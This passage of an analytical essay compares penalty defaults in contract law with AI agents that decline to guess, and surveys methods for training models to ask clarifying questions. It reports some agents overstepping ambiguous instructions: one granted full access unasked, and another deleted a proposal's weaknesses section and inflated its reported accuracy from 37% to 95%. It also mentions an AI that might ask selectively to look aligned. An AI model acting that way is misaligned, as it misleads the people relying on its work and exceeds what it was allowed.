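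An AI assistant that followed Maskin would do the whole task for everyone and offer something extra, such as a faster result, to users who said precisely what they wanted. This would leave no one with unfinished work, but it would also ask for details from the many users whose wishes it could have guessed.

### Whether a lawmaker could know enough

Schwartz and Scott's main objection is practical. They argue that the private bodies that draft the Uniform Commercial Code and the Restatements of Contracts have never been able to create efficient penalty defaults for contracts between businesses and never will be, because designing a good penalty default requires at least as much information as designing a good majoritarian one.

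The drafters would have to know which terms might be efficient in a given trade, which party is better informed, and what the other party needs to learn. They would also have to predict how the better-informed party would respond to each rule, since different rules bring out different information.

Schwartz and Scott illustrate this with carriers and two types of shipper. Suppose the default limits damages to the low valuation. In their model, high-value shippers will propose a different contract if

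*v*(high) − *v*(low) > *p*(high) − *p*(low) + *c*,

where *v* is how much each type values timely delivery, *p* is the price of a contract that fully covers that type, and *c* is the cost of contracting around the default. The left-hand side is what a high-value shipper gains from full cover. The right-hand side is what it pays for that cover, including the cost of arranging it.

This inequality overstates the gain because it assumes that a silent high-value shipper's goods always arrive late. The cap hurts such a shipper only when there is a delay, so the left-hand side should be multiplied by the chance of delay. In the earlier example, full cover is worth 10% of 190, or 19, to a high-loss shipper and adds 7 to the price, for a net gain of 12. If speaking cost 15, these shippers would stay silent, but the original inequality predicts that they would speak. A lawmaker therefore needs to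 know the chance of delay as well as the valuations, prices and costs.

A mistake about one of these quantities, or about which type of shipper is more common, can reverse the choice of rule. Railways, trucking companies and airlines might each need a different rule, and the right rule for each could change over time. Schwartz and Scott point out that the drafters can't hold hearings or call expert witnesses, and lack the money to commission studies.

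Another article from the 2006 symposium, by Oren Bar-Gill in the Florida State University Law Review, supports their view that details matter. Bar-Gill numerically calculated the best cap for buyers whose losses vary along a continuous scale. When communication is cheap, the best cap is well above the average buyer's loss. It rises if buyers are more alike and falls if sellers have better ways to ensure performance. This fits Posner's reading of *Hadley*, but a court would still have to work out how far above average to set the cap.

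Schwartz and Scott trust courts more than drafters to produce defaults, because a court can't keep applying a rule that commercial parties reject. But whether parties reject a rule is a poor test of a penalty default, which lawmakers want some parties to replace. To tell a penalty default that works from an ordinary default that has failed, a court would need to know who was opting out and why, but it mostly sees contracts that have ended in a dispute.

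The objection is strongest when a single code must cover the whole economy, or when a rule must be the best one possible. In *Valuing Modern Contract Scholarship*, Ayres (2003) answered an earlier version of it by arguing that lawmakers can reasonably judge which problem matters most in a particular setting. For example, they may conclude that sellers in some trade know too little about their buyers. That may be enough to choose between two rules, even if it isn't enough to calculate the ideal cap. The developer of an AI assistant has one advantage over lawmakers, because it can try two defaults on different groups of users and compare the results.

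### Pens, Coca-Cola and cake

Three years before the symposium, Posner (2003) argued in *Economic Analysis of Contract Law after Three Decades* that the economic models had become too complicated to guide lawmakers. As Geis summarizes the argument, nobody can confidently measure the key variables, and even someone who could measure one would have no way to add up the effects of them all. Geis tried to measure the variables and add up their effects for *Hadley*.

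He began with a marketing study by Klaus Wertenbroch and Bernd Skiera, who had measured how much people would pay for a pen, a can of Coca-Cola and a piece of pound cake. Each participant named the most she would pay, then the researchers drew a price at random. She had to buy at that price if it was no higher than her offer, and otherwise couldn't buy. Her offer determined whether she bought but not what she paid, so she had no reason to misstate her valuation. The study covered 165 people for the pens and 100 for each of the other products. Most people offered little for the pen, and the average was $1.38, but one offered $16.

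Geis then simulated 10,000 markets of 100 buyers for each product, drawing the buyers' valuations at random from statistical curves fitted to these answers. For each market, he worked out who would speak under the *Hadley* cap and under full liability, how much care sellers would take, and which rule produced the greater total benefit. The cap did better in almost 90% of the trials for pens, 89% for Coca-Cola and 83% for cake. In the pen market, its advantage averaged about $4.80 per hundred buyers, or 5 cents each.

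Only the valuations come from data. Geis assumed the rest:

- Low, medium and high care cost 20, 40 and 75 cents, and lead to performance 50%, 70% and 90% of the time.
- Speaking costs any buyer 5 cents.
- The first 20 cents of a buyer's valuation is an ordinary loss, which every breach causes. The remainder is a special loss, which follows a breach about 90% of the time.
- Once more than 20% of buyers have identified themselves as one type, sellers treat the silent ones as the other type.
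- Sellers compete perfectly.

The 10,000 trials for each product share these assumptions, so a figure of 90% means that the result rarely depends on which 100 buyers turn up, not that the cap has a 90% chance of being the better rule in a real market.

The cap also succeeded for different reasons in different markets. In the pen market, it worked as a penalty default is supposed to: a few buyers with very high valuations spoke up and got high care, whereas under full liability they sometimes stayed silent and got medium care. For Coca-Cola and cake, there were so few high-value buyers that the cap almost never led sellers to distinguish the types. The cap's largest gains came in cases where full liability did lead sellers to distinguish them. In those cases, enough low-value buyers spoke up under full liability that sellers treated all the silent buyers as high-value. Some of the silent buyers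 were low-value buyers for whom speaking wasn't worth 5 cents, and they got more care than they wanted to pay for. The results for these two products support capping damages, but they don't show that the cap brings out information.

Geis varied his assumptions for the pen market, mostly in shorter runs of 500 trials:

| Change in assumptions | Trials in which the cap does better |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
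| Speaking costs high-value buyers $5 | 7% |
| Speaking costs low-value buyers 1 cent | 12% |
| Speaking costs low-value buyers 1 cent, and sellers draw no conclusion from silence until 35% of buyers have identified themselves as low-value | 54% |
| Low care costs 5 cents and succeeds 35% of the time | 29% |
| The same, and high care costs 60 cents and succeeds 80% of the time | 3% |
| Special losses are less certain, and much likelier for high-value buyers | 14% |

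The last row tests a possibility that Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, had raised in theory.

The reversal at $5 is a minor concern for the cap, because few people would spend $5 explaining their needs to the seller of a pen they value at $1.38. The reversal at one cent is more serious. When speaking costs low-value buyers one cent instead of five, enough of them always speak under full liability for sellers to tell the types apart. Under the cap, some high-value buyers still stay silent, and sellers mistake them for low-value ones. A four-cent difference in the cost of speaking is enough to change which rule is better, and Geis had no data on that cost. The result also depends on what sellers infer from silence, as the 54% figure shows.

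The price people will pay for a pen is also a poor measure of their loss if it doesn't arrive. In the model, a buyer who values the pen at $3 will probably suffer a special loss of $2.80 if the seller fails to deliver, although in reality she could usually buy another pen. The Hadleys would presumably have paid much more than £2 to avoid the closure of their mill, and they couldn't buy another shaft in a shop. Geis proposes testing more complicated markets and measuring valuations together with the costs of care and of speaking.

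## Should an AI sometimes decline to guess?

A sales manager at a furniture company tells an AI agent to "delete the old customer records". She means the copies left behind when the company moved to a new database. But "old" could also mean the records of customers who have bought nothing for three years, or of accounts opened more than ten years ago. On either of those readings, the agent would delete the records of people whose sofas are still under guarantee.

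OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, describes a similar case in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI wants its models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions when appropriate. It lists deleting a file among actions that can be hard or impossible to reverse. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026 and wrote, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. The customer records case is difficult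 because a sensible person could act on any of the three readings, and two of them would do lasting damage.

### Asking and forcing

A clarifying question requests information, while a penalty default determines what happens if the information never comes. Suppose the agent asks the manager what she means by "old", but she has gone into a meeting. If it waits an hour and then deletes the records of every customer who has been inactive for three years, it has applied a majoritarian default. If it asks the same question but leaves the records alone until she replies, it has applied a penalty default.

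A penalty default can also draw out information without anyone asking for it. Under *Hadley*, carriers don't have to ask shippers what a delay would cost them. Similarly, if a manager knows that her agent never deletes anything based on a standard she hasn't defined, she has a reason to define it in her first message.

Courts can ask questions, but they still need a rule for when they get no answer. Hoffman's *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents* describes how courts try to learn what the parties understood at the time, sometimes from the sworn testimony of the person who drafted the contract. If the ambiguity remains, they turn to tie-breakers. They may rely on the burden of proof, read the words against the drafter or, as a last resort, treat the contract as void. An AI agent needs a tie-breaker too, because some of its questions will get no reply.

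Tests of whether agents ask enough questions don't settle what that tie-breaker should be. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), for example, remove information from complete tasks so that an agent may need to ask for clarification. But an agent could ask every question it should and still delete the wrong records when nobody answers.

Asking often is also weak evidence that an agent can be trusted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI's willingness to seek human input might indicate that its goals match those of its designers, since a well-aligned system loses less when a human overrules it. But they add that the number of requests isn't enough to establish this, because a system could ask when it expects people to agree with it and act without asking when it expects them to object. A rule against deleting any record until someone has defined "old" is easier to check, because compliance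 depends only on what the manager wrote and what the agent deleted.

### Three ways to make silence costly

The agent could delete nothing until the manager defined "old", while carrying on with anything else she had asked for. This resembles the zero-quantity rule. Similarly, OpenAI's 2025 document recommends that a model say when an instruction is beyond its capabilities and then try to follow the rest. Waiting for a definition protects the records, but it burdens every user who is unclear, including those whose meaning the agent would have guessed correctly.

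The agent could also do only the narrowest safe version of the task. It might delete only records that are old on every plausible reading, such as a leftover copy of an account that was opened fifteen years ago and has been inactive for ten. Or it might move the records to an archive from which staff can restore them. This is closer to the cap on damages in *Hadley*, because the manager gets something without explaining herself and has to speak up if she wants more. The resemblance is closest when most managers want the narrow version, as most shippers in the earlier example were suited by the cap. If most managers want a larger deletion, the narrow version penalizes most of them.

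*Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of AI agents that operate computers, gives two examples of agents that did much more than the narrowest reading of their instructions required. One, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was told to share a user's notes with an acquaintance. The instruction didn't specify a level of access, and the agent left the setting at "Full Access". Another, running on GPT-5, was given an ambiguous instruction to ensure that a proposal was accepted. It deleted the section on weaknesses and raised the reported accuracy from 37% to 95%, when it could have just polished the grammar and style.

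If the agent deletes only the records that every plausible reading covers, the manager may see that some are gone and think the job is finished, a risk that stopping avoids. The agent therefore has to tell her what it left and why. If the plausible readings have no records in common, this approach means deleting nothing.

The agent could also proceed on a stated assumption, writing, for example, "I'm taking 'old' to mean no purchases in three years, and I'll delete those records at six o'clock unless you tell me otherwise." Users who agree don't have to do anything, but a user who disagrees and misses the message loses her records, which is worse than finding the job undone. If the assumption is what most users would want, this is a majoritarian default with notice. It works well for changes that are easy to reverse, such as a spreadsheet's layout, and badly for permanent deletion.

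Arbel and Hoffman discuss a similar arrangement for contracts. The parties name an AI model whose predictions will help fill gaps, and they run it on the draft before they sign. Since both sides can see how the model would fill each gap, any gap that remains is less likely to be an oversight. Both may like the prediction, or one may dislike it but not want to reopen negotiations. The manager isn't negotiating with her agent, so her silence would be good evidence that she agreed with its assumption, provided she had read the message.

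### The argument and its premises

Several writers have compared instructions to AI with human agreements. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a literature review, finds that legal discussion of AI agents mostly relies on the law of principal and agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) cautions, however, that the technical idea of an agent only partly matches the legal one. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that when AI agents write contracts, courts may treat the instructions people gave the agents as the evidence of what those people intended.

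These comparisons stop short of penalty defaults. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Ayres and Gertner to explain why people leave gaps, not to recommend that an AI make silence costly. The parallels drawn here with the zero-quantity rule and the *Hadley* cap go beyond the published comparisons, and so does the following argument. It holds that an agent should make silence costly, instead of guessing, when five things are true:

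1. The principal knows something that the agent needs to know and doesn't.
2. She can supply it beforehand more cheaply than the agent can infer it or anyone can undo a mistake.
3. She won't supply it without pressure.
4. She knows, or soon learns, what will happen if she says nothing.
5. The cost of her silence falls on someone who can supply what is missing.

The manager knows which records she meant. The agent's ability to work that out depends on how ordinary her meaning is, as it did for the models Arbel and Hoffman tested. They also warn against relying on models for one-off deals between people who use words differently. They mention a dispute between an Orthodox cantor and a Miami Beach hotel over whether his Passover engagement obliged the hotel to hold a second Seder, a point on which Orthodox and Reform practice differed. An office can have its own usage too. If everyone at the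 furniture company calls the previous database "the old records", an outsider may not know that.

Consulting several models doesn't solve this problem. Arbel and Hoffman report that their panel of models reached a majority on all but eight of 119 contracts, but they caution that even a unanimous answer isn't decisive when the terms are unconventional.

The agent can also see that the database contains both leftover copies and inactive customers with valid guarantees. The manager may have forgotten the second group. If she has, she won't realize that her instruction is ambiguous unless the agent tells her, so it should look at the records before it asks her to define anything.

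Whether an agent should ask depends partly on whether answering would take the user less work than fixing a wrong guess. Defining "old" takes the manager one line, while rebuilding a customer's history after a wrong deletion could take days, if it can be done at all. For a draft letter, answering a question is more work than correcting a wrong guess, which only requires a revision. The agent may also be able to find the answer itself. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revised Model Spec has a new subsection on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend. If the manager complained to the agent last week about "the old records from before the move", the agent should use that remark before asking her.

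No answer will remove every gap. If the manager replies "older than seven years", the agent still doesn't know whether to count from a customer's first purchase or the last. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce simple speed limits. Given the same driving data, the programs issued significantly different numbers and types of traffic citations. An agent that insisted on a complete definition would never start work. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing AI agents, recommends a more practical standard of seeking clarification whenever the uncertainty could alter the outcome.

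The weakest premise is that the manager needs pressure to say what she means, because she gains nothing by hiding it. If the agent asked, she would probably answer without a penalty. Pressure matters more when she ignores the question, or when the agent is working overnight and has nobody to ask.

Declining to guess may also lead users to write clearer instructions over many tasks. If an agent always copes with vague instructions, its users have little reason to improve them and may not notice when it guesses wrong. If the agent has twice left her records untouched, the manager has a reason to write "the copies in the previous database" next time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an economic model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole that indirectly supports this. In the model, a boss who stays uninformed cannot intervene, which gives a subordinate more reason to investigate for himself.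 By the same logic, an agent that reliably refuses to fill a gap gives its principal more reason to fill it.

A penalty can't influence a manager who doesn't know what her silence will lead to. According to *ADEPTS*, instructions can be ambiguous because users don't realize they need to be specific or don't understand what the agent can do. In commerce, people do sometimes learn what silence means. Arbel and Hoffman cite a field experiment by Yair Listokin, who estimated that buyers value a seller's silence about warranties much as they value the warranties that the UCC implies. OpenAI says it writes down its models' default behaviour partly to make them more predictable, but a manager clearing out a database has probably not read the document. An agent can solve this problem more easily than a legislature can, by telling her as soon as it stops that it hasn't deleted anything and what it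 needs to know.

The manager may also think she has already told the AI what "old" means. OpenAI notes that a ChatGPT conversation can grow too long for the model to process, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. If she defined "old" in the morning and the model can no longer see the definition by the afternoon, stopping penalizes her for a failure of the software. The Hadleys may likewise have been penalized for not giving information they had already given.

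If the agent leaves the records alone, the manager is usually the one left with a cluttered database, and she can fix that with a one-line reply. But if she is passing on a request from customers who asked the company to erase their data, the delay harms those customers, who don't know that the agent exists and can't tell it what she meant. The agent can limit the harm by erasing those customers' records and leaving the others until she replies.

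### Objections

A court is a third party, but the agent works for the person it would penalize. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people are more willing to sign incomplete contracts because they expect a neutral process to fill the gaps. The manager, however, expects her agent to be on her side. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* notes that under agency law, an agent owes its principal a duty of loyalty. A human assistant who left work undone to improve her employer's habits would be doing her job badly.

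However, a loyal assistant would also hesitate to shred files if she wasn't sure which ones her employer meant. She would make him wait only to protect him from a mistake. Courts go further. The *Hadley* judgment denied the Hadleys their damages, and much of the benefit went to later shippers who learned to say what was at stake. An AI that made one user wait so that others would write better instructions would be sacrificing that user's interests to theirs. A loyal agent should stop only if stopping is better for the user who has to wait, counting her future tasks as well as this one, or if she has agreed to it in advance, for instance by choosing a setting that prevents the AI from deleting files when the standard for deletion is undefined.

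A loyal agent may also misjudge when to guess. If training rewarded it for finishing tasks, it may be too quick to conclude that it knows what "old" means. A fixed rule against deleting on a guess leaves less room for that error.

Another objection is that people usually leave details out of their instructions to an AI because they are in a hurry rather than to conceal them, so a rule designed to defeat concealment seems out of place. Nay (2023) observes in *Law Informs Code* that parties to a contract often withhold their preferences for strategic reasons, but in his paper on fiduciaries he attributes the gaps in instructions to "time-limited and cognition-limited humans".

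But the zero-quantity rule also applies to people who didn't bother to write a number, and it keeps them from leaving that work to a court. Similarly, the manager's haste saves her a few seconds but leaves the agent to search for her meaning and her customers to bear some of the risk of a mistake. A question will usually be enough if she is merely in a hurry, and answering it is less trouble than coming back to an unfinished job, so in that case the agent should ask first and stop only if no answer comes. A manager who hasn't decided what she means by "old" is different because she has nothing to disclose yet.

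An AI may also have two principals who hold different pieces of the missing information. The constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models distinguishes operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, from the users of those products. OpenAI warns that users may not see a developer's instructions and may have different goals from the developer. Suppose a software firm operates the agent that the furniture company uses. The manager knows which records she means, and the firm knows whether it keeps backups. If the agent stops because nobody has told it about backups, the penalty falls on the manager, who can't supply that information.

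The agent can avoid this by treating the two gaps separately. It can wait for the manager to define "old", which only she can do. If the operator hasn't mentioned backups, the agent can assume there are none and archive the records instead of deleting them. This gives the operator a reason to say when permanent deletion is safe, but only if it learns that the agent archived the records. The manager may never tell it, because she has what she needs. This approach matches Ayres and Gertner's view that the right penalty depends on who lacks the information, though it leaves open who should speak first, a problem that insurance law has faced for centuries.

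## How language models are taught when and what to ask

An agent that can ask the sales manager what she means by "old customer records" still has to judge whether her answer would be worth interrupting her for. By the 1960s, decision theorists had worked out how to value an answer before hearing it. Researchers have since built that calculation into language models, or trained models with rewards that substitute for it.

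### What a question is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning an answer before deciding. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to AI agents and credit it to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. The agent has a belief *b*, which gives a probability *b*(θ) to each thing θ that the user might want. *U*(θ, *a*) measures how good the action *a* would be if she wanted θ. Without asking, the agent can expect at best

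*V*(*b*) = max over *a* of Σ *b*(θ) *U*(θ, *a*).

A question *q* can bring various answers *y*, with probabilities *p*(*y*), and each answer changes the belief to some new *b*′. The question is worth

VoI(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) *V*(*b*′) − *V*(*b*),

and the agent should ask it if this is more than the question costs the user.

Suppose the agent has narrowed the manager's instruction down to two readings, the leftover copies and the inactive customers. Its choices have these results, in minutes of her time saved or lost:

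| | She means the copies | She means the inactive customers |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the copies | 10 | −20 |
| Delete the inactive customers | −500 | 10 |
| Delete nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the agent thinks it 80% likely that she means the copies, deleting them is worth 80% of 10 minus 20% of 20, or 4 minutes on average. Deleting the inactive customers would lose her almost 400 minutes on average, so *V*(*b*) is 4. Once she answered, the agent would delete the right records and save her 10 minutes, so the question is worth 6 minutes. If answering takes her one minute, the agent should ask. If it were 98% sure that she meant the copies, the question would be worth only 0.6 minutes, and the agent should delete them without asking.

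The same formula covers the case where she never replies. At 80%, the agent should delete the copies, because that is worth more than doing nothing. At 60%, any deletion would do more harm than good on average, so the agent should leave the records alone. It therefore declines to guess only when guessing is worse on average than doing nothing in that particular task.

Expected information gain is a simpler measure. It is the expected fall in uncertainty about what the user wants, whatever the consequences. Entropy, *H*(*b*) = −Σ *b*(θ) log₂ *b*(θ), expresses that uncertainty in bits, and the expected gain from a question is

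IG(*q*) = *H*(*b*) − Σ *p*(*y*) *H*(*b*′).

An 80–20 split has an entropy of 0.72 bits, and the manager's answer removes all of it. Now suppose she asks for a letter, the agent is 80% sure that she wants it formal, and a wrong guess would take her one minute to correct. The information gain is still 0.72 bits, but asking saves her only 0.2 minutes of correction on average.

An agent that chooses questions by information gain can also ask the wrong one. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers may reveal more about her, but only her arrival deadline helps the agent choose.

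### Prompts and thresholds

Dong and colleagues have the model do the calculation itself. It assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, considers several yes-no or multiple-choice questions, and predicts the answers. It then asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and repeats until no question is worth asking.

The tests had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash guess animals, diagnose diseases, recommend flights and shop online. In 18 of 20 conditions, the method did at least as well as the best alternative, even though the alternatives had settings tuned to each task. These alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model reached a set level of confidence.

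Both exceptions occurred when the penalty for asking questions was high. In a guessing game that mixed animals and diseases, Gemini scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, while the best rival scored 3.65. With a penalty of 0.10, Gemini scored 1.38 and the best rival scored 2.28. With a penalty of 0.20, Gemini scored −0.96, although it would have scored 0 by asking nothing. An agent that accurately estimated the value of its questions wouldn't ask them when it expected a net loss, so Gemini probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

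*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) prompts an agent to state two numbers at each step. Action confidence is its estimate of how likely the next action is to help. Request uncertainty is 0 if the request has one correct reading, 0.5 if the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent must ask when request uncertainty is 0.5 or higher. A single confidence score can't separate these cases, because it can be low when the request is vague or when a clear task is hard, and asking the user helps only with vagueness.

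To test the prompt, Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in two existing tests, one of online shopping and one of simulated household chores, so that an instruction might become "put a mug somewhere". Matsnev measured F1, which is high only if an agent asks about most of the vague tasks and few of the clear ones. Averaged over five models, F1 on the household tasks was 73% higher with the two-number prompt than with a prompt for a single confidence score.

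But the models differed widely. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 83% of the vague requests and GPT-5.1 on roughly one in ten. On the household tasks, raising the threshold to 0.75 cut GPT-5.1's F1 from 0.64 to 0.07 but improved DeepSeek-v3.2's from 0.72 to 0.88. The extra number also seemed to interfere slightly with the models' work, since across all the tests they completed 27.0% of tasks with it and 28.6% with the single score. The threshold also ignores stakes, so an agent would ask about the tone of a letter as readily as about a deletion.

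### Why models answer when they should ask

These prompts don't change the model itself, which has mostly been trained to answer. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, point out that ordinary training gives models little guidance on when a question is necessary, and that ratings tend to reward fluent text. A question also looks unhelpful to someone who rates a single reply, because its benefit appears only after the user answers, while a confident guess already looks complete.

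Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found this tendency hard to remove. They trained a model to imitate about 1,300 conversations that included clarifying questions. Its answers improved, but it never asked a question. When they then rewarded it only for correct final answers, it asked for clarification on only 9% of ambiguous queries.

Imitation worked better in *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), where models had to work out what a speaker was referring to. The model that learned from examples asked the right number of questions in 89% of cases that needed two and 67% of those that needed three. Other models used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they earn a high reward. In one run, a model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end of training, it answered after one question in 84% of the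 cases that needed more, yet it earned only slightly less reward than another method that asked enough questions more often.

Research on clarifying questions predates chatbots. In 2018, Rao and Daumé ranked questions by the expected value of a perfect answer. In 2019, Aliannejadi and colleagues studied questions in conversational search and found that one well-chosen question improved the results, according to *Let Me Clarify* (2026). This early work focused on what to ask and assumed that something else would decide when to ask. In 2022, CLAM had a model ask only if it judged a query ambiguous. In 2024, STaR-GATE trained a model on its own most successful conversations. In 2025, Zhang, Knox and Choi scored each question by the accuracy of the answer it led to in simulated conversations. The same year, ACT taught models to choose between asking and answering by contrasting good and bad choices.

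### Rewards for informative questions

Deng and colleagues trained a small separate model, the clarifier, to watch an agent at work. After the agent uses a tool, for instance to look up an order, the clarifier may ask the user a question. Its reward is

log *P*(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log *P*(goal | conversation),

averaged over the words of the goal. *P* is the probability that the clarifier gives to a written statement of what the user wants. The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal easier to predict, and zero if the clarifier asks nothing. Computing the full expected information gain would mean considering every possible goal and reply, which is too expensive.

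Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on 500 recorded attempts at retail tasks from τ-Bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. They then tested it on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. During training, the simulated customer revealed details only in reply to a specific, relevant question. Otherwise the clarifier could have earned its reward by asking for "more details" every time.

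Across five agents, the clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%. It asked 1.2 questions per task and added 0.3 steps. An untrained clarifier nearly five times its size asked 2.6 questions per task, and success fell to 23.0%. The gain was largest on airline tasks, at 5.4 percentage points, but there were only 50 of these tasks, so each agent completed on average fewer than three more.

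The agent Qwen3-8B completed 15.4% of tasks from vague instructions, 17.8% with the clarifier's help, and 18.0% when Deng and colleagues gave it the user's full intentions at the start. Most of its failures therefore had causes other than vague instructions, and a user who specified everything would have gained little. More capable agents generally gained more from the clarifier, up to 6.4 points for DeepSeek-V3.2.

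Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, trains the agent itself. It rewards correct answers and adds one reward for what the model asks and another for when. The first is counterfactual information gain:

log *P*(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log *P*(right answer | the same conversation without it).

If the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 50%, the gain is the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6, which CIGAsk multiplies by 0.3. The probabilities come from a copy of the model that is frozen throughout training. Deng and colleagues instead let the clarifier score its own questions as it learned. When Li and colleagues tried this, their model asked for clarification on only 23% of ambiguous queries, compared with 87% with the frozen copy.

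The second reward depends on a label that says whether the query is ambiguous:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear query | −0.3 | 0 |

The model therefore loses 0.6 in reward when it fails to ask a needed question and 0.3 when it asks a needless one. Taken alone, this reward favours asking whenever a query has more than a one-in-three chance of being ambiguous.

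The main dataset, PACIFIC, contains questions about financial documents, and 16% of the questions are ambiguous. One asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. GPT-4o played the user. It had the intended year but was instructed to answer only the point raised, give no figures and push back on vague questions. An untrained model asked, "Could you provide more context?", received no new information and got the answer wrong. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant and got the answer right.

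On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the correct answers, the trained model scored 0.80. The same base model scored 0.31 when it always answered directly, 0.18 when it always asked first, and 0.48 when a prompt let it choose, though it then asked about clear queries more often than ambiguous ones. Without the reward for when to ask, the trained model asked about only 17% of ambiguous queries. Without the reward for counterfactual information gain, it still asked about 76%, but its answers after asking were less accurate.

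The trained model asked for clarification on 26% of clear queries, and because clear queries far outnumber ambiguous ones, most of its questions were unnecessary. Out of 100 queries, it would ask for clarification on 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. A version built on a different base model, Gemma-2-9B, did so for 81% of ambiguous queries and only 3% of clear ones.

### Whether the agent needed to ask

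An informative reply is no use to an agent that ignores it, and a question is unnecessary if the agent would have succeeded anyway. CLEAT, the method that Huang and colleagues developed, therefore measures what a question adds to the agent's own performance. For a question about *z* at point *h* in a conversation, this is

*g*(*h*, *z*) = *Q*(*h*, *z*) − *V*(*h*),

where *Q* is the expected score if the agent first asks about *z*, and *V* is the expected score if it carries on as it sees fit, which may include asking something else.

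To estimate how much a question improves the agent's score, Huang and colleagues finish the same simulated conversation several times with the same hidden goal. Typically, the agent continues twice without asking, twice after a promising question, and once after a different question. If it scores 0.4 and 0.6 without asking, and 0.7 and 0.9 after asking for the travel dates, that question raises the average score by 0.3. A small additional model, the controller, learns to predict these differences, and the agent learns from the same runs. In use, the controller asks the user a question if it predicts that the question will raise the score.

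The value of a question changes as the agent improves. In one example, a user wants a program that calculates an average from a data file but doesn't say which column to use. Before training, the agent wrote a program that always used the first column. After training, it wrote one that let the user name the column, so it had less need to ask.

Huang and colleagues tested CLEAT on IN3, a set of instructions labelled as vague or complete. The small model Qwen3-4B, trained with CLEAT, asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions and was correct about whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. The untrained model was correct in 65.7% of cases, and the best rival, which was trained on example conversations, in 77.5%. Because the CLEAT model was less accurate overall than on the vague instructions, it must have asked needlessly about more than 16% of the complete ones.

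Asking didn't always recover what was missing. On IN3, CLEAT's questions resolved 68% of the missing details, weighted by importance. On another test, AskMind, they resolved every missing point in only 35% of tasks.

Huang and colleagues also used CLEAT to compare value and information gain as guides to which questions the agent should practise. On airline tasks, the agent succeeded 35% of the time after practising questions with high predicted value, 27% with no guide and 23% with information gain. Each average comes from only three training runs, and information gain helped in four of the six settings. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed to finish the airline tasks.

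### Users who always reply

Training takes many conversations, so all three training methods rely on simulated users. These users know what they want and are available whenever the model has a question, whereas a real manager may ignore the question, answer a different one, or realize that she hasn't decided. Matsnev's test is easier still, because any request for clarification about a vague task reveals the complete instruction. It therefore measures when an agent asks but not how good its questions are.

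Unreliable replies from simulated users can make training less effective. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a much smaller simulated user, the model they trained asked for clarification on only 46% of ambiguous queries. Of the eight replies they checked from the smaller simulator, only one matched what the user was supposed to mean. Li's and Huang's teams both leave tests with real people to future work.

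The stricter simulated users give the model no information when its question is vague, and this pressure teaches it to say exactly what it needs to know. A penalty default would instead put the same pressure on the user.

Real people also respond to questions in ways these simulations leave out. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half were asked none. Two of every three recommendations broke a stated requirement, for example by scheduling an installation too late.

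People who had answered questions spent 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others, and were most likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision that the questions had covered. They also accepted more of the correct recommendations. The assistant had tailored its recommendations to their answers, so some of the extra acceptance may reflect a better fit with their preferences. But a method that counts only the effort of answering will miss the increase in accepted faults.

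### One conversation or many

The methods differ in what makes a question worthwhile:

| Method | What favours asking | What it needs | Do the stakes count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Expected benefit above the cost of the question | A value for each outcome and a cost per question | Yes |
| Matsnev | Request uncertainty of 0.5 or more | A prompt | No |
| Deng and colleagues | A reply that makes the user's goal easier to predict | The true goal, in training | No |
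| Li and colleagues | An ambiguous query, and a reply that makes the right answer likelier | Right answers and ambiguity labels, in training | No |
| Huang and colleagues | A better final score than the agent would get by itself | A scored task that can be replayed, in training | Yes, if the score reflects them |

The methods of Dong et al. and Huang et al. come closest to what a user would want, because they score a question by its effect on the result. But none of the five methods counts anything that happens after the current task ends. If the manager defines "old" today, the agent gets no extra credit if she also defines it in her next instruction.

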